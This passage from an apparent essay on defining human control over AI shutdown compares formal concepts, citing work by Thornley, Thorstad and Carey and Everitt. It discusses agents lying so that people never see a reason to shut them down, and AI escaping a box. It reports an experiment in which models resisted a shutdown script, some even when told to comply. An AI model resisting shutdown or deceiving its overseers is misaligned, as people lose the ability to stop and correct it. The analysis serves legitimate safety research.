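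The narrow concept is also no longer sufficient for human control over shutdown. An agent might never touch the button and might stop whenever anyone pressed it, but still lie to people so that they never saw a reason to press it. Both bridging premises of the toy squeeze are therefore false once the agent can communicate with people or work on the button.

We could restore the premises by moving the bounds apart again. The wide concept could go back to "stops when pressed", and the narrow concept could add the requirement that the agent affects neither the button nor anything people use to decide whether to press it. But this narrow concept would exclude almost every useful agent, and the gap between the two concepts would contain the agents people most want to classify, including those that repair buttons, guard them or give advice.

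### Applying the checklist

The informal concept is still too vague. An agent that presses its own shutdown button and stops has not made itself harder for people to stop, but it has taken the decision away from them. So "human control over shutdown" covers at least two concepts, and the toy squeeze works only for the one about who decides. We also have to say what counts as stopping. Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and that switching off one that has handed its work to other agents may achieve nothing.

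The most disputed bridging premise is that an agent must not cause a press. Thornley treats this condition as part of the shutdown problem, and so does *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the condition because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Goldstein's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) goes further, recommending giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that it shuts itself down if it works out how to escape human control.

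*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) attempts an informal theorem about such a system. The system starts in an inner box that it can escape before it becomes dangerous, and escaping lets it press the button. The theorem assumes that the system's abilities never jump past this warning stage, that it presses the button immediately, and that people don't carry on despite the warning. Even if the proposal works, it doesn't justify saying that people decide whether such a system stops. But it shows that people who want safety may not want exactly the concept that the toy squeeze captures.

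The missing theorem would cover agents that can repair buttons and talk to people, and would show that every agent meeting the wide concept also meets the narrow one. Proving it first requires finding a wide concept that excludes deception and allows honest warnings. The most obvious candidate is that people press the button whenever they would want to if properly informed. This is close to vigilance and has the same problem of the sleeping overseer.

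### What the bounds are good for

Even if the bounds never meet, we can use the wide concept to reject any agent that would ignore a press of the shutdown button, and any definition of human control that such an agent would satisfy. We can do this without first settling the dispute about advice.

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting another problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time and went on to answer more problems. When the instructions also told the models to comply with shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

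The initial result is hard to classify because the researchers told the models to finish a task and warned them that a shutdown was coming, but did not clearly ask them to allow it. With the added instruction, the request is much clearer, and Grok 4's behaviour looks like a failure to stop when asked. The wording still mattered, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that telling three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. Anyone who uses the wide concept as a test therefore has to specify what counts as a press. The title of *ShutdownMod: Turning Any Trajectory into a Shutdown Evaluation* (2026) suggests that such tests need not be limited to one specially designed task.

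The narrow concept can be used to approve agents, but only in limited settings. For example, a program is under human control on any reasonable view if it sorts files in a sealed environment, can't reach its off switch or send messages, and stops when someone uses the switch.

### Whether such properties can be squeezed at all

One objection is that human control depends too much on people's values. Carey and Everitt call vigilance and caution value-laden because both refer to what is really good for the human. They add that if we could write down the human's true utility function, we could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need to give it instructions.

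Control also depends on context. If a ship's autopilot reports an engine fault in technical language, the captain can better decide whether to switch the autopilot off, but a passenger left in charge might panic and switch it off for no good reason. Carey and Everitt accept that an agent is shutdown instructable only in relation to a particular human and interaction.

Dependence on context is not a serious obstacle to a squeeze. Degree of confirmation relates a hypothesis to some evidence, and nobody thinks this prevents it from being defined exactly. Human control could likewise relate an agent, a person and a situation. The two formal concepts in the squeeze would then have to apply to the same combinations of agent, person and situation.

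Dependence on values is a bigger problem, but mainly for applying a definition. A theorem can hold whatever the human's values are. Carey and Everitt prove their equivalence for any utility function, and non-obstruction itself covers many possible changes of values. But we can't check whether a particular agent keeps someone vigilant without knowing that person's values. Dependence on values also makes the bridging premises harder to defend, because people with different values may disagree about whether a persuasive warning leaves the decision to them.

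Restricted versions avoid much of this. Obedience doesn't refer to values, although it requires a definition of shutdown. Thorstad limits the problem to specified circumstances, such as when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe, and Thornley limits one requirement to situations where only the chance of the shutdown button being pressed is at stake. *The limits of corrigibility* suggests techniques for building "some weaker version of corrigibility", such as removing certain motives for manipulation, but acknowledges that they don't solve the problem in theory. Smith's argument about computable functions also began by narrowing the informal concept.

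That precedent is only partly encouraging. Smith's restricted concept still covers everything a clerk can calculate by rule, which is what mathematicians wanted to know about. A restricted concept of human control leaves out advice, repairs and persuasion, which matter a great deal for an agent that talks to the people overseeing it. A squeeze for such a concept could still be useful to engineers who can build a system that cannot do any of these things.
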